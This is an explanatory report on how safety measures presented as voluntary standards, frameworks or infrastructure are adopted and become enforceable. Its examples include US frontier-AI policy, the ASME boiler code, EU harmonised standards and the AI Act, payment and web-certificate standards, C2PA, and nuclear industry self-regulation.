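# Safety Measures Presented as Something Other Than Regulation: Effects on Adoption and Enforcement

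## What it means to present a safety measure as something other than regulation

Even when governments and companies want everyone to follow a safety measure, they may present it as a voluntary standard, a framework, a set of commitments or shared infrastructure rather than as regulation, and say that adoption is optional. This kind of public description is a non-regulatory label. Engineers and environmental agencies have worked with such labels for decades, and US officials now use them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

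On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order inviting AI developers to give the government early access to their models. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), includes a disclaimer that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Under the heading "Voluntary today, baseline tomorrow", the law firm Ropes & Gray warned its clients that voluntary frameworks with many participants tend to become de facto standards of care, and that companies that don't take part could come under informal pressure. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the disclaimer concerns what agencies may compel, while the lawyers were predicting what would happen to companies that didn't take part.

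### Label, legal status and design

A safety measure's label is what the people behind it call it in public. Its legal status depends on who, if anyone, can compel compliance. Its design covers the content of its demands, how precise they are, and whether an outsider could check that they are met. These three can vary separately, so a single scale from soft to hard doesn't capture them.

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) scores international agreements on obligation (whether the agreement legally binds the parties), precision (whether it states unambiguously what they must do) and delegation (whether third parties have authority to interpret and apply it). It argues that each can vary without the others. The US Sherman Antitrust Act binds companies and gives courts a strong role, but its wording is imprecise. Technical standards are precise but not legally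 binding. A declaration with no legal force could have the same content as a treaty. The paper leaves compliance out of its definition of legalization because including it would make it impossible to ask whether legal form improves compliance. For the same reason, the definition of a safety measure's label should not include whether people comply with the measure.

Whether a rule is legally binding is a separate matter from what it is called and how precise it is. A landlord can call a sheet of rules "house guidelines" and still make them binding by writing into the lease that tenants must follow them. A homeowner's "No parking" board beside a public road sounds like a legal ban but has no legal force. A ban on careless driving binds every driver but leaves a court to work out what careless means. The A4 standard fixes the size of a sheet of paper to the millimetre, but anyone may cut paper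 to another size.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is formally voluntary. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that a developer can sign and follow the code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, which is binding law.

A safety measure's label can change without the measure changing, partly because "regulation" has no agreed definition. Inaraja Vera (2025), in *Voluntary Regulation*, applies the word to any government initiative that steers people by persuasion instead of mandates, including federal payments to farmers who take land out of production. An official announcing the same payments could truthfully say that they are not regulation, without changing the programme or the powers behind it.

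A measure's design can also change while its legal status stays the same. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but most of it was written in general language that urged action. Two years later governments added the Montreal Protocol, which was equally binding and far more exact. So a demand to "toughen" a measure may be a demand to change its wording without changing its legal force.

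### Adoption, political acceptance and bite

Adoption has two stages, sign-up and implementation, which public announcements tend not to distinguish. Sign-up is a public promise to follow a measure. Implementation is carrying it out, and it can lag far behind. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016), a review of voluntary environmental programmes, gives several examples of this gap. One is Performance Track, the flagship voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which rewarded facilities that promised to go beyond legal requirements. The agency's Inspector General found that many members had not met their commitments, and that some had more violations and toxic releases than their sector's average.

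Coglianese and Nash treat a programme's effectiveness as depending on how many firms take part and the average effect on each participant. Performance Track peaked in 2008 at about 575 members, out of hundreds of thousands of eligible facilities. If 200,000 facilities were eligible and the members were typical polluters, halving every member's pollution would have reduced the total by about 0.14 percent. The two factors also work against each other. Programmes with generous rewards usually have demanding entry rules, so few firms join, while programmes that are easy to enter attract many. A label that makes joining easy may raise sign-up without improving implementation.

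Political acceptance is a separate matter. It means that legislators, industry groups and the public support a measure or at least stop opposing it. Voluntary programmes do well by this standard. Coglianese and Nash found support for them across political ideologies, and agencies can often create them without asking the legislature. But labelling a measure as something other than regulation does not guarantee acceptance. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House called off the signing of an earlier draft of the June order about three hours before the ceremony, although the draft already contained the disclaimer about licensing. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, had reportedly passed on the worry that "voluntary" review would turn into licensing.

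Bite is the degree to which a measure changes behaviour or brings consequences for those who ignore it. A voluntary standard can have more bite than an unenforced statute if a large enough customer insists on it. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) similarly distinguishes review, which lets government and industry exchange information about a model, from accountability, which usually needs more, including independent evaluation and some way of checking a company's conduct against its stated commitments. BBB National Programs runs industry self-regulation schemes and has an interest in recommending them, but the distinction holds regardless.

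### How a voluntary measure becomes enforceable

Lawyers use the term "soft law" for written norms that no court or agency can enforce directly. Such a norm "hardens" when it becomes enforceable, which can happen even while it is still called "voluntary". There are eight main routes to hardening.

- Incorporation by reference: a legislature or agency cites an outside standard in a binding rule, and everyone subject to the rule must then meet the standard.
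- Procurement: a government buys only from suppliers that follow the measure, so firms that want the contract comply.
- Safe harbour: legislators protect firms that follow a named framework from some kinds of liability, which makes ignoring it expensive.
- The standard of care in negligence: a court deciding whether a defendant was careless looks at what comparable firms do, and a widely followed voluntary practice is evidence of that.
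- Deception law: a regulator penalises a company that publicly promised to follow a measure and did not, because the promise misled people.
- Mandatory disclosure: a law obliges companies to publish their safety policies or report on them, leaving the content to each company but giving outsiders something to hold it to.
- Insurance and contract: an insurer or business partner makes the measure a condition of cover or of the deal, and can refuse a claim or sue if the firm falls short.
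- Control of access to a market: officials who can block a product's sale or export use that power against firms that decline a voluntary request.

Some of these routes need no new law. According to Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, plaintiffs in a negligence case can use a safety practice against a firm that skipped it if the practice is a common response to a recognised risk and experts generally approve of it. The practice doesn't have to be universal. For deception, BBB National Programs points to US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) actions against DoNotPay and Air AI over unsubstantiated AI claims, brought under long-standing consumer protection principles. Lawyers have adjusted their advice in response, and WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) urges companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them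 against what they are telling Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

The market-access route is the bluntest. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and the public lost access to them. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* treats this as an implicit threat to every other developer and connects it to OpenAI's decision two weeks later to limit a launch at the government's request. The connection is an inference, since OpenAI mentioned only the request, but a company could reasonably draw the same one.

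Much soft law never becomes binding. In 2012 the Obama administration published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights, a voluntary code with a name that sounded like a statute, which set out seven rights over personal data. President Obama said openly that he wanted Congress to make its principles law. In 2015 his administration drafted a bill that would have let the FTC enforce them. Industry said the draft would block innovation, privacy advocates said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws, and no member of Congress would sponsor it.

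Liu (2026), in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, compares this failure with the Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which hardened through federal audits and budgets. Liu argues that the White House already had leverage over the agencies it wanted to use the cybersecurity guidance, but none over companies' handling of consumer data, because the government was not Facebook's customer and did not fund Google's IT. Two cases chosen for their contrast cannot establish a rule, and privacy was also the more divisive subject. Still, the comparison suggests looking first at who has leverage over the firms concerned, then at the measure's wording.

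### The selection problem

Comparing voluntary measures with mandatory ones cannot reliably show what a non-regulatory label does, because governments do not choose between the two at random. They often call a measure voluntary because a mandate lacked the votes.

*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2000) presents a formal model in which voluntary agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made an environmental tax infeasible. Earlier, less general work had treated such agreements as a cheap and superior way to head off inefficient regulation. A later chapter, *The design of public voluntary agreements* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2009), links their popularity in the United States to the separation of the executive from the legislature, because a president who cannot get a bill through Congress can still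 launch a voluntary programme. Inaraja Vera recommends voluntary programmes when legislation is politically blocked, citing agriculture, where the regulated community has great power over legislators.

If a voluntary programme achieves little, the label may have led firms to make less effort. Or the opposition that defeated a proposed mandate may also have weakened the programme's content and cut its budget, in which case a mandate passed by the same legislature might have been weak too.

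The bias can also run the other way, as it did in the 33/50 programme. In 1990 the EPA began inviting companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, measured from 1988, in return for public recognition. The agency later declared that releases had fallen by half, but Coglianese and Nash describe a continuing dispute over how much credit the programme deserves. Khanna and Damon attributed a reduction of about 28 percent to participation over the first three years. Vidovic and Khanna found that firms had made most of the cuts before the programme began, which suggests that they joined to claim credit for work already done. Gamper-Rabindran found that the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared when the analysis excluded two ozone-depleting substances that firms had to phase out anyway under the Montreal Protocol. Although the programme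 was labelled voluntary, some of its chemicals were thus already subject to a mandate, and firms faced the threat of regulation on others because the EPA had announced before the launch that it planned to regulate most of the 17.

Firms also choose whether to join voluntary programmes. Those that join tend to be larger, more polluting and more heavily regulated than those that do not, and their managers care more about environmental reputation. These differences would affect their conduct with or without a programme. Agencies rarely record a baseline and seldom have comparable data on non-members. Resources' *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work* describes the same problem in Japan, where members of the Keidanren business federation were on track to hold their greenhouse gas emissions at 1990 levels by 2010. An economic slowdown in the programme's early years made it hard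 to tell whether they had done anything unusual.

Better evidence would control for more variables. A researcher could give two groups of voters, legislators or managers the same text, call it a voluntary framework for one group and regulation for the other, and compare their support or willingness to sign. This isolates the effect of the label, but it captures first reactions more easily than conduct years later. A researcher could also follow one measure through a change in its legal status, ideally alongside a group that the change did not affect. The NIST framework comes close, because it became compulsory for federal agencies and stayed voluntary for private operators. But agencies and companies differ in many ways, and this kind of comparison measures the effect of legal status. Researchers could learn something about the label from it only if officials kept calling the measure voluntary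 after it became binding.

### A step towards law, or a substitute for it

When leaders of six technology companies signed an AI safety accord at the White House in September 2026, Trump told reporters that they understood they had "to self-police". The accord includes the idea that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump's remark suggests that voluntary measures take the place of regulation, while the accord's wording suggests that they may lead to it.

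Liu treats soft law as a foundation for enforceable rules. Officials can draft it quickly and revise it easily while a technology is still changing, then make the parts that work enforceable. Liu adds that somebody has to plan this transition because it does not happen on its own. Wildeford argues that rules written before there is experience to draw on often fail to work as intended, while a practice that companies have already tried gives legislators some assurance that it is workable. Airlines, for example, adopted safety practices through industry associations long before those practices became the basis of federal aviation rules. Wildeford acknowledges that AI may not have the decades that aviation had, and that in the meantime a company can abandon its promise, as Google did when it dropped its commitment not to develop AI for weapons.

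Others think a voluntary measure can succeed even if no statute follows. In their survey of approaches to AI regulation in *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe the position of libertarian writers such as Adam Thierer, who hold that government should enforce existing laws and otherwise help industry regulate itself, through tools such as voluntary standard-setting. Inaraja Vera reaches a similar conclusion on more practical grounds, arguing that voluntary programmes are most useful where no other form of regulation is feasible, including where the regulator lacks the information to enforce a mandate, so it makes little sense to judge them by whether a mandate follows.

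Critics of voluntary measures also expect them to substitute for regulation, and object to them for that reason. Coglianese and Nash report the worry that a voluntary programme makes a problem look handled and takes the pressure off politicians. Research they review suggests that firms may volunteer to keep consumer groups from organising for mandatory controls, or to persuade regulators to delay them. Sacks instead seems to have taken the stepping-stone prediction seriously and objected to the earlier draft of the June order because of it.

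Much of the disagreement is about whether voluntary programmes need the threat of legislation. Coglianese and Nash conclude that they work best when mandatory regulation looms behind them, which would mean that a successful alternative to regulation depends on the threat of it. Inaraja Vera replies that the threat is not necessary and can reduce enrolment. They may disagree partly because they consider different programmes. The farm conservation schemes in Inaraja Vera's *Voluntary Regulation* pay people to take part, and money can motivate them without a threat. The EPA programmes that Coglianese and Nash discuss mostly offered recognition, which is closer to what an AI company gets for signing a safety pledge.

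## Technical standards bodies and how their voluntary standards become binding

Technical standards bodies are organisations, mostly private, in which engineers and other specialists agree on how to build, test or manage something. The standards they publish are voluntary, but legislators, courts and powerful companies have turned many of them into rules that firms have little choice but to follow. One of the best-known American examples is a code for steam boilers.

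### The boiler code

By 1890 the United States had about 100,000 boilers in service, typically running at 80 pounds per square inch, up from 30 in 1850. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), puts the number of explosions at more than 2,000 in the decade after the society's founding in 1880. Insurers had a financial reason to act early. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company developed its own construction standards in 1888, and the boiler makers' trade association adopted them, according to Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*.

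In March 1905 a boiler explosion levelled the Grover Shoe Factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. ASME's *Engineering History* credits the disaster with moving the state to create a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its boiler laws in 1908. Ohio followed in 1911. Manufacturers selling nationally now faced the prospect of a different specification in each state, and that same year ASME formed a committee to write a single one. The president of a boiler company had proposed the committee, and a former member of the Massachusetts board chaired it. ASME describes a volunteer structure that included manufacturers and users as well as officials.

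The first ASME boiler code, published in 1915, was a 114-page book with no legal force. Its backers wanted states to enact it and did not offer it as an alternative to legislation. Boiler makers supported the American Uniform Boiler Law Society, which lobbied states to adopt the code. ASME's *Standards and Certification Chronology* records that in October 1916 ASME set up a committee consisting solely of representatives of states and cities that had adopted the code or were going to. This gave the officials who would enforce the code a formal channel to the engineers revising it. In 1919 Carl Myers, Ohio's chief boiler inspector, and six other chief inspectors founded a national board to make inspectors' qualifications uniform. Myers called it "the enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee", in a statement that appears in the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors'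 *CO Myers*.

By ASME's count, 49 US states and every Canadian province have written parts of its code into law. This takes very little drafting. One section of the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *Code of Massachusetts Regulations* lists outside standards and makes them part of the regulations. It requires each boiler to meet the ASME standards, or other recognised engineering standards, in effect when it was built.

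ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to its code outstanding. Steel was improving over the same period and insurers were inspecting more boilers, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from the code. The code spread because states wanted rules after a disaster, manufacturers wanted the same rules everywhere, and ASME had a text ready. It is hard to see how calling the code "voluntary" contributed to its adoption.

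### Who writes a standard, and who pays

Most standards bodies work in roughly the same way. A member proposes a standard, a working group drafts it, and a larger committee votes on the draft. The body then invites public comments, which the committee must answer before a final ballot. The aim is consensus, which falls well short of unanimity. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), which argues that private standards should play a large part in governing AI, gives a hypothetical example in which civil society groups make up 15 percent of the participants and most of them object to a decision. The committee could still declare consensus if nearly everyone else agreed and it had made a genuine effort to resolve the objections.

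Committee members are usually volunteers whose employers pay for their time and travel. More than 800 people work on the boiler code at any one time. A large company can employ staff who work only on standards, while a consumer group may struggle to send one person to the meetings. Standards bodies get part of their income from selling the finished documents. ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard from the two main international standards bodies, costs 199 Swiss francs.

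A dispute over boiler parts showed the dangers of this arrangement. In 1971 McDonnell & Miller, the leading American maker of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low, faced a new competitor, Hydrolevel. According to Quimbee's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation*, John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that set standards for such devices. James and the subcommittee's chairman worked together on a letter asking ASME how its code applied to designs like Hydrolevel's, and the chairman then wrote the reply. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used that reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

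Hydrolevel sued, and in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, although the society had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The official summary of the case describes ASME's codes as "only advisory" but with "a powerful economic influence", since many federal, state and local rules incorporate them. That influence gave two volunteers enough power to damage a competitor.

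### Incorporation by reference in the United States

Federal agencies cite private standards as a matter of policy. The White House Office of Management and Budget first told agencies in 1980, in Circular A-119, to use voluntary consensus standards in place of their own wherever practical. Congress made the policy law in the National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995. An agency that writes its own standard instead has to explain why. Under the circular, a voluntary consensus body must be open to interested parties, balance their interests and give them due process, including a way to appeal.

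In these documents, "voluntary" describes how a standard was created. The standard still becomes binding once an agency incorporates it into a rule, but only in the edition the agency cited. If the standards body later publishes a better edition, the old one remains binding until the agency amends its rule, so incorporation removes some of the flexibility that makes private standards attractive.

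When a law incorporates a private body's standard, that body can own and charge for a text that the public has to obey. In 2012 Public.Resource.Org, a non-profit run by the open-government campaigner Carl Malamud, began posting such standards online for free. ASTM International, the National Fire Protection Association and ASHRAE, which writes standards for heating and cooling, sued it for copyright infringement in 2013, arguing that they needed the sales revenue to keep producing standards. A district court sided with them in 2017. The federal appeals court in Washington sent the case back in 2018, and in September 2023 it ruled that posting incorporated standards for non-commercial purposes was fair use.

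The standards bodies had offered little evidence of lost sales, although the documents had been online for years. One likely reason is that professionals buy the latest edition, while the law often cites an older one. The ruling left the copyright in place, and someone who sold copies or posted an edition that no government had adopted would have a weaker defence.

### Presumption of conformity in Europe

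The European Union gives standards legal force without making them compulsory. Under its New Approach of 1985, legislation sets only "essential requirements" for a product and leaves the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission requests these from recognised standards organisations, chiefly CEN and its electrical counterpart CENELEC. It reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A product built to the standard is then legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity"). A manufacturer may ignore the standard and prove compliance some other way, but must then work out its own technical solution and defend it to the authorities.

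The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, considered the status of these standards in *James Elliott Construction* (2016). An Irish builder had put crushed stone containing pyrite under a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked. The builder sued the supplier, and the dispute depended partly on a European standard for such stone. The court held that it could interpret the standard, even though a private organisation had written it, because a harmonised standard becomes part of EU law once the European Commission has published its reference in the Official Journal. The court left Irish judges to decide under national law whether the stone had been of acceptable quality, so the standard did not become mandatory. The Commission says it responded to the ruling by strengthening its oversight of drafting and by moving references from the Journal's series for notices to its series for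 legislation.

Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, an Irish transparency group, then asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, and a lower court upheld the refusal in 2021. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment and found an "overriding public interest" in disclosure (Euronews, 2024). If a standard affects whether a product can lawfully be sold, people have a right to read it. In both cases the judges gave more weight to a standard's legal effects than to its official description as voluntary.

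### Private gatekeepers

Some standards never enter a statute but become binding in practice because companies that control access to a market require them. In December 2004 the major card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, published the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which sets security requirements for anyone who handles card data. A council set up by the networks maintains the standard but has no power over merchants. The networks enforce it through contracts. Their rules bind the bank that processes a merchant's payments, and the bank's contract with the merchant requires the merchant to comply. If thieves steal card numbers from a merchant that didn't comply, the network charges the bank, and the bank recovers the money from the merchant. The merchant can also lose the ability to take cards. After hackers broke into the American retailer Genesco in 2010,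 Visa charged Genesco's banks more than $13 million. Genesco ultimately paid and sued Visa to recover the money.

Almost every business that takes cards has therefore agreed to follow PCI DSS, but Verizon's *Payment Security Report* for 2020 found that only 27.9 percent of the organisations it studied had maintained full compliance in 2019, down from 55.4 percent in 2016. Many of the others had passed an assessment and then stopped meeting some requirement. Nevada decided that contracts were not enough and in 2009 passed a law requiring businesses that accept cards to comply with the standard.

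Browser makers enforce voluntary standards in a different market, the one for website certificates. To show that a site is genuine, its owner gets a certificate from a certificate authority, a company that vouches that the site's encryption key belongs to that web address. A careless authority could help an impostor pose as a bank. Browser makers and certificate authorities agree on the rules for issuing certificates in the CA/Browser Forum, which began in 2005. Its Baseline Requirements took effect in 2012. The forum cannot punish anyone, but browser makers decide which authorities their software trusts. If Google removes an authority from Chrome's list, visitors to sites that use its certificates see a full-page security warning, so site owners don't want to buy that authority's certificates.

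In September 2015, Google discovered that Symantec, one of the largest sellers of certificates, had issued one for google.com without permission. Symantec said it had been running a test, and it dismissed the employees involved. Google demanded that Symantec publicly log all its new certificates from June 2016. In January 2017 an outside researcher found more improper certificates, and in March Google announced that its investigation had grown from 127 certificates to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated and misleading, but Google controlled Chrome and could stop the browser from trusting Symantec's certificates. It did so for the older certificates in April 2018 and began rejecting the rest from Symantec's old systems that October. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for about $950 million and a minority stake.

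Entrust lost its position over more routine failures. In early 2024 it learned that it had issued about 26,000 certificates with a required field missing. Under the Baseline Requirements, it had five days to revoke them, but it at first declined, saying revocation would disrupt its customers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, compiled a list of similar lapses and asked Entrust for a plan. On 27 June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing a pattern of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Chrome's cut-off took effect in November, and Mozilla and Apple imposed their own that month. Certificates issued earlier kept working until they expired, which gave customers time to switch. In January 2025 a rival, Sectigo, announced that it was taking over Entrust's public certificate business.

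Nobody had shown that the missing field endangered any user. Google and Mozilla cared more about whether Entrust would follow rules it had helped to write. A government regulator would probably have had to hold a hearing and defend its decision in court, but Google could act by publishing a blog post and updating its software. This speed gives the Baseline Requirements stronger enforcement than many statutes have. It would be alarming if the gatekeeper had poor judgement or competed with the firms it was judging.

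### Standards for AI, and a law that had to wait for them

To conform to ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assess the risks and effects of its systems, assign responsibilities and check its own performance. An outside auditor can certify that it does so. The standard doesn't limit what an AI model may do, so a certificate is evidence about a company's procedures and only weak evidence that any particular system is safe.

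European officials considered using it for the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The Commission decided it was unsuitable because the standard and the Act had fundamentally different concepts of "risk" and different purposes for the management system. ISO management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, while the Act is about harm to other people's health, safety and rights. A company could manage risks to its own objectives very well and neglect the risk of harming others.

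CEN and CENELEC therefore had to produce new standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, which the committee missed. The committee also missed the August 2025 deadline set in an amended request, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The Commission had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of detail and how they fitted together.

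The law's rules for many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and companies would have had to comply without the standards that were supposed to show them how. In June 2026 Parliament approved a package of amendments, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) presents as simplification, and the Council of member states gave the final approval, as reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The package postponed those rules to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. The missing standards were one of the stated reasons.

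As of October 2026, CEN and CENELEC had published one harmonised standard for the EU AI Act, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. The Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, and it points developers of those models to a code of practice, which does not carry the presumption of conformity.

The Act never required anyone to use harmonised standards, but in practice legislators treated them as indispensable, so a private committee's slow progress delayed the statute by sixteen months. The Act lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies fail, but in February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so. The delay has also disappointed people who think the law is too demanding. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only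 gained time.

### Provenance and agent identity as infrastructure

Some AI safety measures look more like technical infrastructure than rules. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes a specification for recording where an image, video or audio file came from. A camera or image generator writes a record of how it made the file, adds a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents), and signs the record with a digital key. Software that opens the file computes the fingerprint again and checks the signature. If someone has altered the file without recording the change, the fingerprints no longer match.

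But anyone can strip the record out, and many platforms do so automatically when a user uploads a file. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video carrying C2PA data to eight social platforms. Only YouTube gave viewers any indication that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description. Several of the companies running those platforms belonged to the coalition, so this is another example of companies signing up without fully implementing the standard.

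Legislators have begun to close this gap. The AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a machine-readable way, and from 2 December 2026 this requirement covers systems that were already on the market before August 2026. A 2025 California law requires large platforms, from 2027, to detect provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. Neither law names C2PA, but it is the obvious candidate for meeting both requirements.

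Identity systems for AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, are at an earlier stage. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents that would, among other things, tie an agent's actions to a responsible person or company and help detect and undo harmful ones. It compares these systems to HTTPS, the protocol that secures web traffic. Commercial versions already exist. In October 2025 Visa introduced a protocol with which a shopping agent signs its requests, so that a merchant can tell it from a malicious bot. Visa could put pressure on agents to sign without a statute, because it already has contracts with the banks behind most merchants and could one day treat an unsigned agent as a fraud risk.

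Firms may adopt one measure more readily than the other because the benefits go to different people. Mueller and Yoo observe that firms have strong reasons to adopt standards that make products work together, and much weaker reasons to adopt standards that cost money without an immediate return. A merchant who can recognise a legitimate agent loses less to fraud, whereas a social network that labels fake videos mostly helps its viewers. Calling both measures infrastructure does not change these incentives, and adoption of C2PA will probably depend more on legal pressure.

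### Could private standards govern AI?

Mueller and Yoo think that private standards are the best realistic option for AI, though not an ideal one. They compare them with government regulation as it actually works, where regulators know less than developers and move more slowly. The EU's first draft of the AI Act assumed that each system would serve a particular purpose, and legislators had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared. When private standards compete, users can choose between them. Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth for connecting devices to local networks because of its better range and speed. The designers of today's internet protocols insisted on testing working software first, which helped those protocols prevail over a more elaborate set that many governments had backed. Mueller and Yoo would leave governments to enforce companies' promises, prevent anticompetitive behaviour and keep the threat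 of regulation in reserve.

JTC 21 is a difficult case for the claim that private standards bodies work quickly. Mueller and Yoo could answer that it was writing standards to fit a statute, and they do warn against standardising an immature technology. But if private bodies are quick only when no law depends on their work, governments will find them less useful as partners.

The most serious objection is that industry dominates the committees. Companies can pay for more participants, and their engineers may steer a technical choice without outsiders noticing. It is unclear whether industry holds a majority on JTC 21. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry "still represents the majority of participants". A year later it cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than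 half of the experts. The membership may have changed, or the answer may depend on who counts as independent. Outsiders cannot check, because the committee's platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and a code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's affiliations.

Non-industry groups do have some influence there. Small Business Standards, an EU-funded association of small businesses, runs the working group on risk and quality management, and the European Trade Union Confederation leads a task group on inclusiveness. The EU pays the main consumer organisation in standards work about €1.37 million a year, which covers all subjects, not only AI. An article in The European Files defends the system, arguing that it gives academia, industry, societal representatives and small firms a voice. Still, the Commission concedes that such organisations struggle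 with the length and cost of the process.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained in July 2025 to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. The Ombudsman pointed out in a letter during the inquiry that the Court of Justice had ruled on access to finished standards but not on access to minutes or lists of participants. The Commission maintained that these documents are not part of EU law and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), issued on 25 November, found no maladministration. It accepted that the Commission meaningfully reviews standards before approving them, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

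Among other replies to the charge of capture, Mueller and Yoo point out that companies also lobby regulators. This is true, but an American agency usually has to publish its proposed rules, respond to comments and defend the result in court. They also argue that companies have conflicting interests and so keep one another in check. The certificate market supports this argument, because browser makers did not want to expose their users to bad certificates and had the power to punish the sellers. It is harder to find such a check among the leading AI companies, several of which invest in, supply and buy from one another.

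Their third reply is that better rules can prevent capture. For example, a committee could require consensus within each group of participants, so that industry could not outvote everyone else. This might work, but it would slow the committee down. Mueller and Yoo also admit that ISO and IEC, the most prominent venue for AI standards, fall well short of what they have in mind, since independent experts and civil society groups cannot take part directly and the finished documents are behind a paywall. This weakens their article's central comparison, because they judge regulation by its actual record but rest much of their case for private standards on institutions that would still need reform.

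## Industry self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals after major accidents

A trade association usually has far less power over its members than browser makers have over certificate authorities, whose access to customers the browser makers control. American nuclear utilities nevertheless set out to police themselves after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, as did American chemical companies after the Bhopal gas leak in 1984. Both industries called this self-regulation. The nuclear programme has a good reputation. The chemical programme may have prevented accidents, but evaluations have found that it did not reduce pollution and may have increased it.

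### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, a presidential commission concluded that meeting government requirements did not guarantee safety. It wanted strict federal standards and also wanted the industry to set and police its own. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit they fund according to the number of reactors each owns. Most of its directors have been chief executives of the companies it inspects. Its first chief executive was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral from the nuclear navy, which had an outstanding safety record. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* links INPO's insistence that plants find and correct their own faults to the navy's influence.

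By 2010 INPO had about 400 employees and was inspecting each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. An inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up the results. It also watched the plant's crews handle simulated emergencies. INPO paid salaries comparable to the industry's, so it could hire people who knew as much as the operators they were inspecting.

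INPO graded each site from 1 (best) to 5 and kept the grades confidential. A 5 meant problems serious enough to shut a plant down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At an annual conference, its president met privately with the chief executives of all 26 utilities and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. About 40 percent of sites received a 1, and INPO congratulated only those at a larger dinner. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes the private session as a forced ranking from best to worst, which put strong pressure on the executives at the bottom.

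According to Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), utilities came to believe that a disaster at any one plant would endanger them all. They also faced little direct competition, so they could lend staff to a struggling plant without helping a rival take their customers.

Insurance added financial pressure. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures plant owners against losses on their own sites, had access to INPO's grades and charged less for well-rated plants. It also required owners to belong to INPO or show that they had equivalent oversight. By 2010 no owner had tried to qualify without belonging to INPO, and one that did would probably have put its cover at risk.

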